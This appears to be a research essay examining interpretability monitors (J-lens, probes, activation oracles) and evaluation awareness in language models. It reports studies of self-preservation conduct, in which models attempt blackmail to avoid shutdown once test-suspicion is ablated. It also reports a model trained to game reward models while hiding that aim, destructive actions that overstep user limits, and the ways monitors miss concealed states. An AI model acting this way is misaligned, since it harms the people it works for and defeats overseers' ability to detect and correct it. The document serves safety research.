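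| Dataset | Probe on the middle token | Probe on the last token | J-lens detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| AQuA | 62% | 73% | 77% |
| LogiQA | 46% | 56% | 72% |
| TruthfulQA | 73% | 56% | Above 76% |
| HLE-Bio | 55% | 52% | About 60% |

The last-token probe looks useful on BonaFide but is close to chance on HLE-Bio. The better token to read also varies by dataset, so someone who had tuned a probe on TruthfulQA would have picked the wrong token for LogiQA.

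The detector in the last column measures how well activations align with chosen J-lens vectors. It combines readings from many layers and from every stage of the reasoning, whereas each probe reads a single token, so the comparison doesn't establish that directions with a causal basis make better monitors. A fair comparison would use an ordinary probe that reads the same layers and positions.

A better argument for monitoring directions that the model uses is that further training can help keep them accurate. In the toy layer $y = 3h_1 + 0h_2 + 5h_3$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ both equal $c$, so monitors on either are equally accurate. If $h_1$ stops tracking $c$ during further training, the output gets worse, and training that rewards a correct output will counteract the change. The output doesn't depend on $h_2$, so $h_2$ could drift and its monitor could fail with no change in the model's behaviour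 to warn users. The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues studied may be partly vulnerable to this failure, since some features that moved its score hardly affected the model's answers.

A change of context can break a monitor in a similar way. If a probe relies on something that accompanied deception in its training data, such as a formal tone, it will fail in contexts where that feature no longer predicts deception. A direction that helps produce the deception is less likely to have this problem.

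This is only a tendency, though. Further training can move the computation from $h_1$ to another coordinate, so that a monitor on $h_1$ no longer tracks it. A direction that the model uses for deception may also have harmless uses, such as writing dialogue for a dishonest character, which would cause false alarms. If two monitors had equal error rates, I expect most engineers would choose the one with causal support, and they would be right to, but they would still have to measure the error rates again in the new setting.

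A signal can also be good at detecting something other than what its name suggests. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a baseline model with three further-trained versions. The developers fine-tuned the second version on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks. The third also had reinforcement learning, after which it cheated often and misbehaved more widely, and the fourth had safety training as well. Gurnee and colleagues gave all four versions 40 ordinary coding requests, forced each reply to begin with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the J-lens's top ten. The baseline had essentially none of these words, while the other three had many, even when asked for a credit-card number validator, where cheating would gain nothing.

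This distinguishes these models from the baseline very well. But the words were already common in the second version, before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. They may reflect an association between code and documents about cheating, so they are weak evidence that the model planned to cheat on a particular request.

### Explaining good behaviour in a test

The claim that a model behaved well because it suspected a test means that it would have behaved differently without the suspicion. A monitor can't establish this, however accurately it detects the suspicion, because the suspicion could be present without affecting the decision. Testing the claim requires removing the suspicion and checking whether the behavior changes.

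Gurnee and colleagues did this with a well-known blackmail scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email, where it learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. When the model read the emails about the affair, the J-lens listed "leverage" and the first fragment of "blackmail". When it read about the shutdown, the J-lens listed "survival" and "threat". But "fake" and "fictional" had appeared early in the prompt.

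The researchers collected 28 words and fragments that express this kind of suspicion, including "scenario", "benchmark", "simulation" and "mock". They ablated the matching J-lens vectors at every token position in the layers where the J-space operates, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| Result over 180 runs | Normal model | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning says that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
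| Attempts at blackmail | 0 | 13 |

If the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would fall on the same side of the comparison by chance only about once in 5,000 experiments. The runs share just six prompts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, but the difference is probably real. The model still refused in most of the ablated runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong regardless of its own situation. Suspicion of a test therefore can't fully explain its good behaviour, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude only that this suspicion is one cause.

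The review that Anthropic invited offers a more mundane explanation. A J-lens vector is a direction that makes the model say a word, so removing the vectors for "fictional" and "simulation" may only stop the model from writing such words. Banning the words from the output might produce the same drop in stated suspicion. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and each sentence influences the next, so a run that never mentions a test may end differently from one that opens by saying the situation is a test, even if the ablation didn't change the model's underlying assessment.

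The normal runs provide some evidence against this explanation, as the review also points out. In 52 of them (about 29%), the model never said it suspected a test, and none of those 52 ended in blackmail. If silence about the test were enough to produce blackmail at the ablated rate of 7%, we would expect about four attempts in 52 runs, and the probability of seeing none would be about 2%. The comparison is imperfect because the runs in which the model chose not to mention a test may differ in other ways. For example, it may have said nothing because it had already decided to refuse.

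Experiments could separate the two explanations more directly:

| Experiment | If only the written words matter | If the internal suspicion matters |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the 28 words from the output and leave the activations alone | Blackmail rises as it did under ablation | Blackmail rises less, or not at all |
| Fix reasoning that never mentions a test, and ablate only during the final decision | No change | Blackmail becomes more likely |
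| Ablate while the model answers without written reasoning | No change | Blackmail becomes more likely |

Both could be true in part. A further control would ablate 28 other words that often occur in the model's reasoning, to check whether disturbing the reasoning in general causes the same change. The original list also includes the fragment "fals", so ablating it might affect how the model handles falsehood generally.

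There is some evidence that the words themselves can affect what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which inserting or deleting remarks about a test in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions, and another, of open models, in which such edits had at most small effects on the answers. So the review's explanation is plausible, but how much it accounts for probably depends on the model and the task.

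Anthropic ran a broader version of this experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. In the company's report, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior". The model cooperated more with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results changed little. According to thezvi, the steering made the model state its awareness less often but had much less effect on its unstated awareness. One would expect this pattern if the intervention acted largely on the model's words.

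Even a clean causal effect does not settle how the model will behave in ordinary use. The model may behave worse there because nothing looks like a test. Alternatively, it may recognise misuse partly by assessing whether a request is a test, and it may do the same with suspicious requests from real users. In that case, the ablation removes a safeguard that would still work after release. One could distinguish these possibilities by checking whether the same representations become active on real requests for harmful help, and whether inhibiting them there makes the model more compliant.

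### When an audit finds nothing

A clean test record can be weak evidence of safety. In the blackmail experiment, the normal model made no attempts in 180 runs. Even taken at face value, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, by the usual 95% limit. Changing the model's activations was also enough to produce behaviour that none of those runs had revealed.

A search of the activations has the same weakness if it is done in the wrong place. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all strategic or misaligned thinking goes through the J-space. They found that a model can do sufficiently automatic work outside it, such as continuing a text in Spanish, and they write that "a sufficiently practiced misaligned behavior might do likewise". An empty J-lens readout is therefore least informative about the model's most thoroughly learned behaviour.

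The weight of a negative result depends on two rates. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the thing is there. Let $s$ be the probability that the method finds it if it is there, and $f$ the probability of a false alarm if it isn't. After the method finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If the initial suspicion is 10% and the method catches 95% of cases with 1% false alarms, finding nothing lowers the suspicion to about 0.6%. If the method catches only 32% of cases with 10% false alarms, finding nothing lowers it to 7.7%, a drop hardly worth reporting.

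For most hidden states nobody knows $s$, because nobody has labelled examples of what a model silently thinks. For example, researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning. A falling count could mean that the model notices fewer tests or that it mentions fewer of those it notices. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute in which the count was misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned a test in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5, but when the testers asked afterwards, it identified the evaluation in 45.5% of cases, up from 12.5%.

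To get labels, Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a property researchers want to study. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models, the X100 series, that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained the model not to mention tests or the sign in its reasoning, and used the § as the label for its unstated suspicion that it was being tested.

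The § sign follows the idea of an evaluation fairly well. The model added it to 5% of its answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, when the prompt identified the model as an X100. Telling the model that this was an evaluation raised the rate to 94%, and telling it that this was not an evaluation kept the rate below 1% on every dataset in the steering test. But the model mostly uses the sign when prompts look like exam questions. It did so on almost every question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and seldom on safety tests. Across prompts, the sign correlated moderately with the original model's remarks about test questions (rank correlation 0.42) and slightly negatively with its remarks about someone testing its intentions (−0.09).

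Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. They compared ten probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens readouts, and activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation in ordinary language. They built all of these on the original model, so none could have learned what § means. The table gives AUROCs at the position that worked best, just before the model starts reasoning.

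| Test set | Best J-lens score | J-lens with Anthropic's word list | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user requests) | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The J-lens scored highest, but its median of 0.717 is from the best of 22 scores at the best of 11 positions, both chosen after seeing the results. An auditor who had to choose in advance might well have used Anthropic's list and got 0.531, which is close to guessing. The BBH results are also doubtful because the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

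An AUROC of 0.717 roughly corresponds to the second detector in the example above, which has a catch rate of 32%. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that allows 10% false alarms catches about a third of the cases. So a negative result from this J-lens score on a new model should hardly change our view of whether the model has evaluation awareness.

The scores in the table were measured before the model had written any reasoning. The model may sometimes recognise a test only later, in which case the probes had nothing to detect yet. But probing later didn't generally help, and scores on WildChat and Triggers fell to near chance deeper into the reasoning. The task was also easy in some respects, because the model relied on obvious cues and had learned to announce its conclusion with a special symbol. A model that recognised subtler tests and gave no sign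 of it would presumably be harder to read.

One of the ten probes uses a direction that works for steering but fails for detection. It is a mean-difference direction between prompts that describe an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use. Its AUROC on Triggers was 0.443, no better than guessing. But steering along it towards "evaluation" raised the use of § on the same test set from 4.8% to 45.7%, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. The steering acted on six layers at once, at a strength the researchers had tuned, while the probe read one layer. Someone who saw only the steering results would still have trusted this direction far too much as a monitor, and they would have wrongly dismissed it as unrelated to evaluation if they had seen only the AUROC.

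Positive findings are easier to support than negative ones, because one good example can be enough. Gurnee and colleagues tested a model trained to please the systems that score its answers, including by catering to their known biases, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens readouts even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but never in those of a comparison model. Neither word appeared in the logit lens readouts. But the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor would have had to notice them in a list of 25 made up mostly of ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

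Another tool found suspicion that Claude Opus 4.6 had not stated. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their case studies by other means, such as different interpretability methods and changes to the prompt. These checks are a reasonable way to confirm a suspicion the tool has reported, but they can't show how many suspicions it missed.

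### Accepting a statement as true

Researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false. For example, if a model believed that nobody was testing it, its behaviour in a test would be a better guide to its behaviour elsewhere. They usually do this with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on thousands of invented articles and textbook passages that treat the false statement as fact. This method needs a new training run for every set of facts.

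Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tag, then tested it on new false facts, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They use "believe" to mean only that the model behaves as if the fact were true, and they count answers that act on the fact and never mention the prompt as its source. The share of such answers on simple questions rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts.

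A model could get such a score by pretending to believe the false facts. To check for this, Sutradhar and Roger fitted a J-lens to the original model and measured how strongly words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers as the model processed each token of an answer. False facts in the tag gave high readings in the original model, but in the newly trained model their readings were about as low as those for true facts. This was still true after a round of reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the prompt.

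The comparisons make this stronger evidence than most negative results. Models that had learned one false fact by the older method gave low readings for that fact and high readings for other false facts, so the lens can detect recognised falsehood even after fine-tuning. Where a model would have rejected the fact, the researchers fed it an answer written by the new model, so that it couldn't get a high reading merely by writing "that is false". This meant the original model was reading text it would never have written, which might by itself bring up words like "wrong". But the results were similar when the models only read the prompt, so this probably explains little of the difference.

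A low reading therefore counts against the simplest kind of playing along, in which the model repeats a statement while internally marking it as false. It doesn't rule out other kinds, because a model writing a fantasy novel needn't mark every sentence as false, and the model being tested may treat the tag as the setting of a story. One could test this by asking the original model for a story in which New York is the capital of Canada and taking the same reading. If that reading were also low, the method couldn't distinguish belief from fiction.

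Training may also have lowered the reading directly. The researchers had edited any doubt about the tagged fact out of the documents, so the model learned not to write "false" after such a tag, and J-lens vectors are the directions that make it write such words. It might have stopped preparing to write "false" while keeping its old knowledge somewhere the lens doesn't measure. If an intervention that raised the "false" coordinate made the trained model abandon the tagged fact, that coordinate would still affect what the model relies on, and its normally low value would be stronger evidence that the model accepts the fact.

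The model's behaviour gives further reasons for caution. When a user repeatedly challenged a fact, the new model held on to it less often than models trained on that fact alone. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the share of answers that acted on the fact reached about 0.9, but the share that did so without citing the prompt never exceeded 0.2, so most of the time the model was visibly following the tag.

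Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believes statements about its own situation, because its behaviour doesn't show whether it believes them or is going along with them. These statements matter most for safety tests. In early trials with scenarios like the blackmail one, putting a fact in the tag did not clearly work better than putting the same text in the ordinary instructions.

### What recent system cards cite

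The main evidence about alignment in the public summaries of Claude Opus 5.5 is behavioural. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model achieved the best scores so far on an automated audit, which puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on the model's abilities and risks, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

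Anthropic also relied on observed behaviour when it last changed that rating. It had rated the risk "very low" before the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, then raised it to "low" because models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Behavioural evidence of this kind needs no theory of representation, but a good audit score shows only that the testers found little. It supports a conclusion about ordinary use only if the model would behave in much the same way when it did not suspect a test.

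The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses the model's internals to address that condition. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores several internal states from 1 to 10. For evaluation awareness, a score of 6 or more is supposed to mean that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

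This score is worded as a causal claim, but it is based on readouts, and a readout near a choice can easily be irrelevant to it, as "Spanish" was when Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage. The 43% is better understood as the share of transcripts in which a judge found a causal connection between readout and choice plausible. It may be useful for comparing models if the judge is equally lenient with each.

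cheema complains that the card offers little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The experiment on Opus 4.6 shows what such an estimate could look like. Anthropic could inhibit the relevant representations in a sample of audit scenarios and publish the change in each kind of misbehaviour, together with the results of inhibiting unrelated representations. To deal with the objection about suppressed words, it could repeat part of the experiment without written reasoning.

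The summary for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that Anthropic's interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive" as it takes them. A readout could support the claim that the model's activations encode the actions as transgressive. Finding out whether this awareness restrains the model, encourages it or has no effect would require an intervention. A readout might still be enough for a monitor, once someone has measured how often it fails.
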